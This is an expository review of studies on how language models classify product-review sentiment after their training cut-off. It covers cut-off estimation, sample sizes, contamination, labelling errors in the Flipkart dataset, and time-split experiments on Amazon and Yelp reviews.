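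*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that a model's knowledge may extend up to a few months past its stated cut-off, so a 30-day buffer can be too short. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026), a test of an AI system on physics olympiad problems, treats contamination as possible whenever the test was public before the model's release. Splitting the reviews at the release date is safer if the model's weights do not change afterwards, but it leaves less time to gather reviews before a newer model replaces it.

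Asking a model for its training cut-off is unreliable. In *Harness or Model?*, a DeepSeek model answered July 2023, October 2023 and July 2024 when asked repeatedly. Researchers have instead developed two methods that infer the date from what a model knows.

One method tests a model's knowledge of dated events. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) started with about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025. A language model turned some of them into about 8,400 questions. The researchers then selected by hand 1,713 questions whose answers would have been hard to predict, such as the date of an actor's death. There were about seven questions for each week. The same language model scored each tested model's answers from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct ones. An algorithm then searched for dates at which the average score changed abruptly, with a penalty for each additional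 date so that it would ignore small fluctuations.

For xAI's Grok-4, the algorithm found breaks in November 2024 and January 2025, close to the stated cut-off of November 2024. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, it found one break in September 2023, although the stated cut-off was in mid-2024. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, it found two breaks. The model's average score was 1.25 until February 2023, then 0.93 until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Only the second break matches the stated cut-off of January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the two breaks may correspond to different stages of training.

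The first break may have another cause. It falls in February 2023 for twelve models from nine developers, and it seems unlikely that so many training runs had a boundary in the same month. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the web text that developers share may contain less about later events. As with dated reviews, a fall in scores on dated questions may not be caused by the training cut-off. Instructions given in training can also affect the estimate, because a model may refuse to answer questions about events it has read about. Pęzik and colleagues therefore tracked refusals separately.

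The other method uses perplexity, which tends to be lower on text similar to the training data. Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's average perplexity on each month's versions and took the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cut-off for Wikipedia. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) later applied the method to five more models.

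The effective cut-off can be years earlier than the stated one. The training data for RedPajama, an open model, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model's perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Recent collections of web pages include many old pages, and the developers' software had not recognised different versions of the same article as duplicates. Three models whose developers had deliberately included extra copies of Wikipedia from March 2020 had their lowest perplexity on versions from that date.

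Reviews resemble news articles more than Wikipedia, because people add new ones and seldom rewrite old ones. Cheng and colleagues also tested New York Times articles, with 500 for each month, and perplexity rose in early 2020, when the models' web data ended. Researchers could run the same test on reviews, but each month would contain different texts, and perplexity could rise because customers had begun to write about less predictable things. The lowest point in perplexity is not always sharp, so Cheng and colleagues recommend treating the result as a range of dates. Their method requires the probability a model gives to each word, and these probabilities are unavailable for many closed models. It also gives a separate date for each source, so a cut-off estimated from news may be wrong for reviews.

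An uncertain cut-off makes a real loss look smaller. Suppose a model is three points less accurate on reviews written after its training data end, and researchers test it on 12 months of supposedly later reviews. If the training data actually extend four months into that year, a third of the "later" reviews are not later, and the measured loss is only two points. Placing the cut too late has a similar effect on the earlier group, which then includes reviews from after the training data ended. If w is the share of the later group that is really earlier, and u the share of the earlier group that is really later, then:

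measured loss = true loss × (1 − u − w)

If w is one third and u is one quarter, a three-point loss would appear as 1.25 points. This assumes that accuracy drops all at once at the cut-off. If it declines gradually, accuracy is similar on reviews from just before and just after the cut-off, so misplacing a few months of them matters less.

### How many reviews a test needs

A small difference between two scores can arise by chance, since each test uses only a sample of reviews. Suppose a model is 76% accurate on earlier reviews and researchers want to detect a fall of one point. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want 80% power, meaning that if accuracy really has fallen by one point, they have an 80% chance of detecting it. With separate samples of equal size, each period needs:

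n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × p × (1 − p) / d²

n = 7.84 × 2 × 0.76 × 0.24 / 0.01² ≈ 28,600 reviews

Here p is the accuracy, d is the fall to be detected, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the chosen risk and power. Because d is squared, detecting a three-point fall takes only a ninth as many reviews as detecting a one-point fall, or about 3,200 per period. With 331 reviews per period, as in the Flipkart set Wang and colleagues used, a fall would have to be about nine points to have the same chance of detection.

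A same-period baseline needs fewer reviews because both models are tested on the same ones, and only the reviews that exactly one model gets right affect the difference between them. If these make up 6% of the test, detecting a one-point difference takes about 7.84 × 0.06 / 0.01², or 4,700 reviews. Comparing an older and a newer closed model across two periods takes about twice as many per period, because chance affects the difference between the models in both periods.

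These figures assume that reviews are independent, which is not quite true. If a model gets one review of a product wrong, it may get others wrong for the same reason. With m reviews per product and a correlation of r between the model's errors on them, researchers need 1 + (m − 1) × r times as many reviews. Ten reviews per product and a correlation of 0.05 would raise the number needed from 28,600 to about 41,500. The calculation also leaves out chance differences between training runs, which adding test reviews cannot reduce.

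### Why theory cannot replace the test

Ideally, one could calculate how well a model will do on later reviews without collecting any new star ratings. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the error of a model that is trained on one population of texts (the source) and used on another (the target). It applies to tasks with two possible answers, such as positive and negative. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model h in a given class satisfies:

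target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + 4 × √((2d × log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m) + λ

For a time split, the source error is the model's error rate on earlier reviews. The divergence measures how much the two periods differ for this class of models. It is twice the largest change, from one period to the other, in how often any two models in the class disagree, so it runs from 0 to 2. The square-root term accounts for the error in estimating the divergence from m unlabelled reviews per period, and d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class is. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates on the two periods that any single model in the class could achieve. It is large if there has been a lot of concept drift, because no single model then does well on both periods.

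None of this gives a useful number for a modern language model. The standard version of BERT has about 110 million adjustable values. If we use that as a rough figure for d and take a million reviews from each period, the square-root term is about 226, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. Even a simple classifier that adds up weights for 10,000 words gives a term of about 2.2.

The divergence is a problem even with unlimited data. Researchers can approximate it by training a classifier to tell earlier reviews from later ones. If that classifier is wrong 25% of the time, half the divergence is about 0.5, which adds 50 percentage points to the limit. But the classifier might succeed only because it relies on the names of new products, which don't necessarily make a review's sentiment harder to judge.

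Calculating λ would also require star ratings from the later period, and researchers who had those could measure the model's error directly. Ben-David and colleagues note that their limit is relative to the best joint model because they make no assumption about how the two populations are related, so they cannot guarantee an absolute error rate.

Later versions of the theory have had the same difficulty. In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) tested existing limits on image classification tasks and found that all were too loose to guarantee anything. Much of the looseness came from the terms for sample size. They obtained much tighter limits with a newer method that relies more on the particular data, but limits would have to be tighter still to be useful for detecting a loss of one or two points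 on reviews.

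## The Flipkart tests of chat models on newly released reviews

The simplest way to test a closed chat model on later text is to use reviews published after its training data ends. Wang and colleagues tried this in February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since OpenAI had not disclosed the training data, they assumed that ChatGPT might have been trained on any language dataset from before 2022, and used only datasets released in 2022. They chose the Flipkart collection for product reviews. They reasoned that even if ChatGPT had been trained on many older reviews, text changes over time, so newer reviews would still test how it handles unfamiliar data.

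### Ten models and 331 reviews

Vaghani and Thummar's collection contains 205,053 entries on 104 types of product, from electronics to clothing. Wang and colleagues kept only reviews of 150 to 160 characters, or about 28 words, to make the experiment easier to run. That left 331 reviews, or 0.16% of the collection. A larger test was difficult because ChatGPT had no programming interface at the time.

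The length filter excludes two-word reviews such as "great product", which are easy to classify. Reviews of 28 words have room for both praise and complaint. Three of the five examples that Wang and colleagues print use "but" to draw a contrast. The test may therefore be harder than one based on a random sample of Flipkart reviews.

The prompt asked for a one-word answer on whether "the following sentence" was positive, neutral or negative. DeBERTa-L and BART-L are not designed to follow such prompts, so the researchers used versions fine-tuned to predict whether one sentence follows from another. These versions can classify a review by predicting whether a statement such as "this review is positive" follows from it.

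| Model | Developer | Parameters | F1 on Flipkart |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 175 billion | 60.6 |
| DeBERTa-L | Microsoft | 435 million | 60.6 |
| Flan-T5-L | Google | 11 billion | 58.3 |
| BART-L | Facebook | 407 million | 57.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 57.5 |
| text-davinci-003 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 57.3 |
| OPT-66B | Meta | 66 billion | 44.5 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 20 billion | 39.4 |
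| GPT-J-6B | EleutherAI | 6 billion | 28.0 |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 176 billion | 28.0 |

By the parameter counts that Wang and colleagues list, ChatGPT is 400 times the size of DeBERTa-L, yet the two models tied. DeBERTa also dates from 2020, so its pretraining text is older than ChatGPT's. The tie is only weak evidence that a year or so of extra text doesn't make a large difference on these reviews, because the two models differ in so many other ways.

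Chance alone could account for the order of the top six. For a score near 60% on 331 reviews, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 331) ≈ 0.053

That margin is about five points either way, while only 3.3 points separate first place from sixth. The formula is for accuracy, and the margin for F1 can be wider when one class is rare. A direct comparison of two models could be more precise because all the models classified the same reviews, but a 3.3-point gap in accuracy would exceed its margin only if exactly one of the two models was right on fewer than about 9% of the reviews. Wang and colleagues do not report that percentage.

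T5's exact score is a smaller uncertainty. Microsoft's results page for the project lists it as 58.8 and gives 58.3 as the score of T0, a different model. The page also warns that running the code will not reproduce the final results, because the researchers had to process some of the models' answers by hand.

The bottom four models clearly did worse, but perhaps not because they misunderstood the reviews. GPT-J and BLOOM come from different developers and differ in size by a factor of about 30, yet their scores are identical on seven of the study's eight classification tasks. Most likely, both models repeated the same answer for nearly every question, or the researchers had to treat their unusable answers the same way. A program that always answered "positive" would get a macro F1 of 28.0 on a three-class test in which about 72% of the reviews were positive.

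### What an F1 of 60.6 means

That program would also be 72% accurate, so a low F1 on this test does not have to mean that a model was usually wrong. Wang and colleagues do not state how they averaged F1 over the classes, and the choice can change the score by more than 20 points. Suppose a model classifies 100 reviews as follows (the numbers are invented):

| True label | Answered "positive" | Answered "neutral" | Answered "negative" |
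|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (80 reviews) | 72 | 6 | 2 |
| Neutral (6 reviews) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Negative (14 reviews) | 1 | 1 | 12 |

The model is right on 85 of the 100 reviews. Its F1 is 92.3 for the positive class, 80.0 for the negative class and 14.3 for the neutral class. Macro F1, the plain average of the three, is 62.2. Weighted F1, which weights each class by its size, is 85.9. Micro F1 pools all the answers before calculating precision and recall. It equals accuracy when every review gets exactly one answer, so here it is 85.0. A macro F1 of about 60 could therefore come from a model that classifies most reviews correctly but fails on a few neutral ones.

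The number of classes is also unclear. The collection has three labels and the prompt offered three answers, but Wang and colleagues list Flipkart as a two-class task. If they left out the neutral reviews, every "neutral" answer was wrong, and the neutral class had an F1 of zero. Averaging over all three classes would then limit any model that ever answered "neutral" to a score of 66.7, and ChatGPT's 60.6 would mean an average of 90.9 on the other two classes. The "two" may be a mistake, since the same table lists three classes for a task with only two possible answers. Their random-guessing score of 20.0 does not resolve this, because equally common classes would give 50 with two labels, 33 with three and 20 only with five.

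### Labels from a word list

The Flipkart labels are based on the text of each review, not the customer's star rating. According to Baselight's *Flipkart Product Reviews With Sentiment Dataset*, a copy of the collection's description, the creators labelled the reviews with VADER, a program that scores sentiment using a list of positive and negative words and a few rules. They then checked the labels by hand, and classed reviews as neutral if they were lukewarm or combined a positive with a negative point.

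The examples in Wang and colleagues' paper suggest that the check missed many labeling errors. One customer calls an appliance the "worst product" and reports that "smoke came out" the first time it was used, but the review is labeled "positive". ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 both answered "negative", which counted as an error. Another customer writes that an inverter works fine but arrived bent in a messy box. Both models answered "positive". The label is "negative", although the creators' own rule would make the review neutral.

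ChatGPT disagreed with the label on four of the five printed reviews, and each time its answer was at least as defensible as the label. Wang and colleagues chose the five as case studies, so these five reviews cannot show how common wrong labels are among the 331. They do show that label errors account for part of the gap between 60.6 and 100. A more capable model would not close that part of the gap, and might score lower than a model that made the same mistakes as VADER.

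### Reviews without dates

The test depends on the reviews being newer than ChatGPT's training data, but nothing in the collection shows that they are. Its six columns hold the product's name and price, the rating, the review's title and text, and the sentiment label, but no date. According to Baselight, the creators copied the reviews from Flipkart's website in December 2022. Flipkart has been in business since 2007, so a review copied that month could have been a day old or several years old.

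Some of the 331 reviews may therefore have been online before ChatGPT's training data ended, and could have been included in that data. Mixing old reviews with new ones also makes any loss in performance look smaller, as a misplaced cut-off does.

The same confusion could easily recur with *Flipkart Review Dataset* (2025), which was published in October 2025 and contains 194,276 reviews of 104 types of product, again without dates. The number of product types and much of the description closely match those of the earlier collection, so this is probably largely the same data without the sentiment labels. A researcher who went by the release date would assume these reviews were written in 2025, but many had probably been public for almost three years by then.

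Wang and colleagues tested no reviews from before 2021, so even with correct dates, a score of 60.6 could reflect a large fall since the cut-off, no change or an improvement. They acknowledge the omission and suggest a comparison with earlier reviews as future work.

They also doubt that the reviews were out of distribution. Product reviews are common on the internet, so ChatGPT's training data may have included much similar text, and they call for new datasets from rarer domains. This doubt matters more for a general claim about robustness than for a retailer. The missing dates are the more serious flaw for a retailer, who needs to know how a model handles ordinary reviews of new products, even if they closely resemble old ones.

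### A second test, with the stars in the prompt

A later benchmark of chat models' trustworthiness used the same collection and reported far higher scores. It covered 16 models and drew 400 reviews at random, without the length filter. GPT-4 scored 95.2 and ChatGPT 90.3. The three Llama 2 models from Meta, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, scored 96.2, 96.6 and 96.5. Only Vicuna-7B, with 74.0, and Baichuan-13B, with 40.3, scored below 80.

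The two tests differ in at least three ways, so ChatGPT's rise from 60.6 to 90.3 does not measure progress. The benchmark's prompt included the customer's star rating along with the title and text of the review. A model could get most reviews right without using the text, by answering "positive" for four or five stars. The random sample also included short reviews, which are usually clearer. And the benchmark reported micro F1, which a small neutral class barely affects.

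The benchmark paper suggests overfitting as a possible reason that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 outscored the 70-billion-parameter version. On Flipkart, the difference is 0.1 points, which is less than one review out of 400 and too small to need an explanation.

The effect of the set-up is even clearer on DDXPlus, the medical dataset that both tests used alongside the reviews. Each test asked models to diagnose 100 synthetic patients by choosing from a list of about 50 conditions. ChatGPT scored 20.2 in the test by Wang and colleagues and 83.0 in the later one. Wang and colleagues had asked for a one-word answer, and found that ChatGPT tended to offer suggestions and recommend a consultation instead of naming a disease. In the later test, people read the answers that automatic matching had failed to recognise. ChatGPT may also have changed between the tests, but a gap of more than 60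 points on data from the same source is weak evidence about medical knowledge and no evidence about the effect of time.

### Llama 2 and Mixtral on the text alone

Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, returned to the original filter of 150 to 160 characters. They found about 1,200 reviews of that length, while Wang and colleagues had found 331. Neither team explains the difference, which might come from removing duplicates or from a different version of the collection. Yang and colleagues tested the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x7B on the first 300 of these reviews.

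Without any aids, Llama 2 13B was 75.7% accurate and Mixtral 80.7%. For Llama 2 7B, the paper gives an accuracy of 71.3% but an average recall of 81.3%. One of these is probably a misprint, because the two figures must be equal when recall is weighted by class size, and they agree to within rounding in all the other Flipkart results. The lower figure fits better with the model's F1 of 79.3, since F1 is higher than accuracy wherever else precision is above 90%, as it is here.

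These results help explain the high scores in the benchmark that included star ratings. Llama 2 7B scored 96.2 on that benchmark and about 71 here. Micro F1 normally equals accuracy, so a difference in averaging cannot account for the 25-point gap. The stars in the prompt and the choice of reviews are more likely causes, though Yang and colleagues also asked for answers in a strict format, which they suspect distracted the models.

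Yang and colleagues assumed that the reviews were out of distribution for all three models. This assumption is less safe for Llama 2 and Mixtral than for ChatGPT, because Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and Mistral AI released Mixtral that December, when the labelled Flipkart collection had been public for months. Both models could have been trained on the test reviews, a problem known as contamination.

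### Rewriting the reviews first

If a model does badly on recent reviews because their wording is unfamiliar, it might help to reword them before classifying them. Yang and colleagues tried two ways of rewording, and each model rewrote the reviews it then classified.

With in-context rewriting, the model gets a few examples of familiar text, rewrites the new review in the same style, and then classifies the rewritten version.

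The other method, the Analytic Hierarchy Process, breaks the work into smaller steps. The model looks for odd words or phrases, rewrites the review without them, chooses the clearer of the two versions and judges whether anything abnormal remains. It can repeat these steps before it classifies the text and checks its answer. The original prompts were designed to catch deliberate tampering. Yang and colleagues also wrote a second set for detecting unusual language. In the last step of this set, the model checks whether the predicted sentiment is right and can correct it.

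The table gives accuracy followed by weighted F1, both in per cent.

| Model | No rewriting | Hierarchy, original prompts | Hierarchy, adapted prompts | In-context rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 71.3 / 79.3 | 77.3 / 82.5 | 81.3 / 75.8 | 67.3 / 76.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 75.7 / 80.9 | 80.5 / 84.2 | 86.3 / 87.5 | 75.2 / 81.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 80.7 / 84.6 | 84.7 / 86.8 | 84.4 / 86.3 | 85.0 / 87.1 |

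The clearest gain is for Llama 2 13B with the adapted prompts. Its accuracy rose by 10.6 points, or about 32 of 300 reviews, which is too many to put down to chance. Mixtral's gains of about four points, or 11 to 13 reviews, are less certain.

Accuracy can mislead here. With the adapted prompts, Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose by ten points while its F1 fell by 3.5, as one would expect if it had begun to call almost every review positive. In a set with 80% positive reviews, always answering "positive" would give 80% accuracy and a weighted F1 of 71. Yang and colleagues noticed that the models often gave a more neutral or positive tone to sentences that were not explicitly negative. If most Flipkart reviews are positive, as in most review collections, this bias would raise accuracy even though the rewritten text had lost some of the customer's meaning.

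The gains that look real may have little to do with unfamiliar wording. The hierarchical method lets a model work on a review several times, and the adapted version also lets it reconsider its answer. Both could help just as much with a review from 2015. In-context rewriting tests more directly whether the wording is the problem. It lowered the accuracy of Llama 2 7B by four points and barely changed that of Llama 2 13B. Mixtral did improve, and Yang and colleagues suggest that it may have trained on text closer to the Flipkart reviews, but that would not explain why rewriting the reviews helped.

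An experiment on older reviews suggests that rewriting itself can lower accuracy. Madine (2024), in *Bridging Distribution Gap via Semantic Rewriting with LLMs to Enhance OOD Robustness*, had Llama models rewrite Amazon reviews in the style of other Amazon reviews before classifying them. The reviews already had the right style, so rewriting should have made little difference, but the accuracy of Llama 3 8B fell from 74.2% to 50.0%, and that of Llama 2 70B from 78.6% to 64.5%. The models seem to have lost or altered some of the opinions as they rewrote. Madine used equal numbers of positive, neutral and negative reviews, so a drift towards a positive tone would have lowered accuracy.

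In the same study, rewriting worked better when a second model was trained on the rewritten text. Madine had a language model reword both the training reviews and the test texts, without giving it a style to copy, and fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small model similar to BERT, on the results. Accuracy rose from 82.6% to 84.9% on Amazon reviews and from 40.2% to 67.2% on tweets. Training and test texts from the same rewriter were more alike, and RoBERTa could learn how the rewriter expressed each sentiment. A zero-shot chat model is not trained this way. Madine tested changes of source, from Amazon reviews to tweets and film reviews, so the gain may not carry over to reviews from a later year.

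### No tests of newer models

The newest models in these Flipkart tests date from 2023. Nobody appears to have published a test of a 2025 or 2026 model on the Flipkart collection, or on other product reviews written after the model's cut-off.

The old Flipkart scores, such as Llama 2's, are a poor guide even to later models in the same family. *The Moving Target*, a 2026 audit of open chat models, compared three successive generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma on five benchmarks related to trust. Scores changed between neighbouring generations by much more than chance would explain, and the researchers advise against carrying a score over to a later version without retesting.

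Newer benchmarks try to avoid questions that appear in training data by generating their own. In *TrustGen*, Huang, Gao and colleagues built a platform that the Hoover Institution describes as automatically generating new test cases so that models cannot have memorised them. This helps against contamination, but a generated review would not show how customers write about this year's products. Studying that requires dated reviews from real customers.

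## Time-split experiments on Amazon and Yelp reviews

The Flipkart tests included no earlier reviews for comparison. Since 2018, several groups have made that comparison by fine-tuning their own models on the Amazon and Yelp archives, which date each review. In these experiments, pretrained models often score as well on later reviews as on earlier ones, or better. A model trained on newer reviews usually does better still, so an old model's age does lower its score. The loss ranges from almost nothing to about 22 points, depending on the age of the training reviews, what the model learned in pretraining and the scoring method.

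### BERT on Amazon reviews

Koh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on a million Amazon reviews from 2000 to 2013, then used it to predict the star ratings of 20,000 reviews from 2014 to 2018, with 4,000 from each year. It predicted 76.0% of these ratings correctly, compared with 75.0% for the reviews it was trained on. Models normally do better on their training reviews than on new ones, so the later reviews were probably easier to rate.

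To find out what the model's age cost, they trained a second BERT on reviews from 2014 to 2018 and tested both models on the same later reviews. The newer model was ahead by 0.7 points on reviews from 2014 (76.1% against 75.4%) and by 0.8 points on those from 2016 (77.1% against 76.3%). The largest gap was 1.1 points, in 2018. With these scores, the change from the training reviews to each test year splits into a change in difficulty and a loss from misalignment:

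2014: 75.4 − 75.0 = (76.1 − 75.0) + (75.4 − 76.1), or +0.4 = +1.1 − 0.7

2016: 76.3 − 75.0 = (77.1 − 75.0) + (76.3 − 77.1), or +1.3 = +2.1 − 0.8

The later reviews were one or two points easier, which more than offset the loss. They may have been even easier than that, because the starting figure of 75.0% comes from reviews the model had already seen.

One year's sample is barely large enough to detect gaps this small. If one model was right and the other wrong on 6% of the reviews, the 95% margin of error for 4,000 reviews is about 0.8 points. But the gap was consistent across the years, and the margin for all 20,000 reviews would be about 0.3 points, so the loss is probably real. It amounts to about one extra mistake per hundred reviews.

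Most of the old model's million training reviews probably date from the few years before 2014, because Koh and colleagues drew them at random from an archive that grew quickly. The test would have been harder for a model trained only on reviews from the early 2000s.

### Later Yelp reviews are easier

On Yelp, the same design gave a larger loss and a much larger change in difficulty. Koh and colleagues trained BERT on a million reviews from 2006 to 2013 and tested it on reviews from 2014 to 2019. Its accuracy was 71.4% on the training reviews and 76.0% on the later ones. For 2018, the year with the largest gap, the old model scored 76.7% and a model trained on 2014–2019 reviews scored 79.6%:

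76.7 − 71.4 = (79.6 − 71.4) + (76.7 − 79.6)

+5.3 = +8.2 − 2.9

Koh and colleagues report a gap of 3.1 points in their text, slightly more than these averages imply. Either way, someone who looked only at the old model's scores would have seen a five-point improvement and missed the three-point loss.

The exact size of the Yelp loss is uncertain. Koh and colleagues say they drew 1,000 reviews per year for testing, which does not match their stated total of 20,000 reviews over six years. If 1,000 per year is right, and the models again differed on 6% of reviews, the margin of error for a single year would be about 1.5 points.

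*Examining Temporality in Document Classification* (Huang and Paul, 2018) had already found that Yelp reviews became easier to classify over time. Huang and Paul used logistic regression, a simple method that adds up learned weights for words and short phrases. They left out neutral reviews and gave each period's model the same number of training reviews. For restaurant reviews, when the training and test data came from the same period, the F1 score (weighted by class size) rose with each period, from 82.9 for the earliest reviews to 90.2 for those from 2015–17. For hotel reviews, it rose from 82.3 to 88.0, with a slight dip in between. Amazon music reviews did not show the same pattern.

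Huang and Paul suggest that the way people write Yelp reviews changed in some way that made sentiment easier to detect. The mix of ratings might also have contributed. Huang and Paul equalised the number of reviews in each period but not the share of positive ones, and weighted F1 tends to rise when the more common class grows.

### An unfamiliar kind of product

A change of product can cost a model much more than a few years' difference in dates. In another experiment, Koh and colleagues trained BERT on Amazon reviews from four categories (books, films and television, home and kitchen goods, and electronics) and tested it on 23 others. It scored 75.4% on new reviews from the familiar categories and 75.2% on clothing reviews. This looks like almost no loss, but a model trained on clothing reviews scored 83.0%:

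75.2 − 75.4 = (83.0 − 75.4) + (75.2 − 83.0)

−0.2 = +7.6 − 7.8

Clothing reviews are much easier to rate than reviews in the four training categories, and this hid almost all of the performance loss caused by the model's unfamiliarity with clothing. That loss was about seven times the largest loss over time on Amazon.

Clothing was an extreme case. Koh and colleagues found a gap of 2.0 points for pet supplies and smaller gaps or none for most other categories. They drew only about 1,000 evaluation reviews per category, so a two-point gap could be due to chance. The model trained on four categories scored 72.6% on a second sample of clothing reviews, 2.6 points below its score on the first. Some comparison models were also trained on far fewer than a million reviews, which would make the measured losses too small.

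Training on more varied products helped. The model trained on four categories scored 79.7% on garden products, while a BERT trained on the same number of reviews, all of books, scored 75.5%. The books-only model also did worse on most of the other categories, though usually by less.

Both kinds of change occur together when customers review a type of product that did not exist during training. In the experiment on time, most of the later reviews were probably about familiar types of product, so the loss on reviews of new types could be larger than the average of about one point.

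### More than a decade between training and test

Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, tested models with much older training data. They drew 40,000 Amazon reviews per year from 2001 to 2018, divided them into six three-year periods and kept the first 50 words of each review. They counted four and five stars as positive and everything else as negative. The scores below are F1 for the negative class, which makes up about a fifth of the reviews. The "old" models were trained on reviews from 2001–03 and the "newer" ones on reviews from 2013–15.

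| Type of model | Old model on 2004–06 | Old model on 2016–18 | Newer model on 2016–18 | Gap on 2016–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 41.6 | 37.7 | 59.7 | 22.0 |
| GloVe | 44.9 | 42.8 | 64.7 | 21.9 |
| GloVe with ELMo | 55.3 | 57.5 | 69.1 | 11.6 |
| BERT | 63.1 | 65.9 | 75.2 | 9.3 |
| RoBERTa | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 | 5.0 |

GloVe gives each word a fixed set of numbers, based on the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. ELMo, BERT and RoBERTa adjust the numbers to the surrounding sentence, and fine-tuning further changes the internal numbers of BERT and RoBERTa.

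The old RoBERTa model scored four points higher on the latest reviews than on those from 2004–06, but five points lower than the newer model. Agarwal and Nenkova therefore distinguish deterioration, a fall in a fixed model's score over time, from the benefit of retraining it on newer data. They found no deterioration on Amazon reviews for RoBERTa, BERT or ELMo, but retraining helped every type of model. A model trained on reviews from 2016–18 would probably have scored even higher than the newer model, so the last column may understate how far an old model falls behind one trained on reviews from the test period.

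These are also the widest time gaps in the experiment. Averaged over all the test periods, training on newer reviews instead of those from 2001–03 improved performance by 2.5 points for RoBERTa, 4.7 for BERT and 10.3 for GloVe.

F1 for the negative class makes the losses look larger than accuracy would. If a model's precision and recall are equal, it wrongly labels as many positive reviews negative as it does negative reviews positive. With a fifth of the reviews negative, its error rate is then:

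error rate = 2 × 0.2 × (1 − F1)

This gives 10.4% for the old RoBERTa model and 8.4% for the newer one. A five-point gap in F1 would therefore mean a gap of about two points in accuracy, for training reviews that were 12 years older. This is close to what Koh and colleagues found with BERT on Amazon, although their model chose among five ratings and most of its training reviews were probably not as old.

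Pretraining seems to protect a model by teaching it about words that are rare or absent in the labelled reviews. Agarwal and Nenkova also found that size mattered less than the choice of pretrained model. A compressed RoBERTa with 82 million parameters had a gap of 6.3 points, smaller than the 9.3 points for BERT, which has 110 million. RoBERTa's developers pretrained it on all of BERT's text and several other collections, some of them newer, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of more text from that of newer text.

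Words that were already in use when a model was trained can also cause errors on later reviews. In *Sentiment analysis under temporal shift*, Lukes and Søgaard (2018) found that some words in product reviews changed polarity over time (concept drift), so that a word once typical of praise came to suggest a complaint, or the reverse. This most affected models that relied on a few highly predictive words. Lukes and Søgaard significantly improved these models' accuracy on later reviews by choosing the words more carefully.

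### Newer labels or newer text

A developer can update an old model with newly labelled reviews, which show how customers now rate products, or with unlabelled text, which shows only how they now write. Comparing the two updated models can help identify why the old one does worse on newer reviews.

Luu and colleagues did this with GPT-2 on Yelp reviews from 2013 to 2019, after measuring how quickly the labelled data went out of date. The labelled data held about 126,000 reviews, roughly 18,000 per year. F1 fell by an average of 0.26 points per year of difference between training and test data, or a little over one point in five years. The correlation between the gap in years and the drop in F1 was only 0.30, and the slope was not significantly different from zero.

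Performance fell much faster on other tasks in the same study. GPT-2's loss was 7.72 points per year, with a correlation of 0.98, when identifying the party of the US politician who wrote a tweet. The loss was 5.46 points for identifying which of three news organisations had published an article, and 0.96 for classifying names in tweets as people, places or organisations. For summarising news articles, it was 1.38 points on a different scale, which measures overlap with a reference summary.

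Luu and colleagues compared the 10,000 most frequent words in each year and found little change in Yelp reviews, while the vocabularies of tweets, news and scientific papers changed considerably. The words that matter most for sentiment may change faster. *Neural Temporality Adaptation for Document Classification* (Huang and Paul, 2019) ranked words by how much they reveal about a review's rating and compared the top 1,000 from each period. For Yelp restaurant reviews, 91% of these words were the same in 2012–14 and 2015–17, but only 69% were the same in the earliest and latest periods. For Amazon music reviews, 52% were the same in 1997–99 and 2012–14. Some of this change is probably due to chance, because many words ranked near 1,000th are about equally informative.

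Luu and colleagues then combined labelled data from the earliest or latest year with further pretraining on text from either year, or with no further pretraining. The table gives F1 scores on the latest test year, which is 2019 for Yelp and 2020 for tweets.

| Labelled data | Further pretraining | Yelp star rating | Party of a tweet's author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest year | None | 58.3 | 48.4 |
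| Earliest year | Earliest text | 60.1 | 47.5 |
| Earliest year | Latest text | 62.3 | 50.8 |
| Latest year | None | 58.3 | 78.0 |
| Latest year | Earliest text | 62.3 | 76.9 |
| Latest year | Latest text | 62.3 | 78.3 |

On the tweets, newer labels raised the score by about 30 points, while newer text raised it by about two. Republicans wrote more than twice as many of the tweets as Democrats in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. A model can learn new topics and names from unlabelled tweets, but not which party now talks about them. Luu and colleagues conclude from their experiments as a whole that newer text is no substitute for newer labels.

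The Yelp results differ from this pattern. Newer labels made no difference without further pretraining, while further pretraining on Yelp text raised the score by two to four points. Even text from the earliest year helped, so much of the gain probably came from practice with the language of reviews. With old labels, the latest text gave 2.2 points more than the earliest text. This suggests covariate shift with little concept drift, meaning that customers in 2019 still attached much the same stars to the same words, and the model's remaining difficulty was with the wording.

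The evidence for this is weak. Two of the Yelp settings have identical scores on both the early and the late test, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. Luu and colleagues also give the early year as 2013 in one table and 2014 in another.

On Amazon, where the reviews span 18 years, training on new labels improved the models more than pretraining on new text. Agarwal and Nenkova fine-tuned each model on old reviews, continued its pretraining on newer reviews without their labels, and then fine-tuned it on the old reviews again. This raised F1 by an average of 1.4 points for BERT and 0.3 for RoBERTa, compared with 4.7 and 2.5 from training on newly labelled reviews. Customers' use of words may have changed more over 18 years than over six. There may also have been too little text, as each period had only about 120,000 short reviews.

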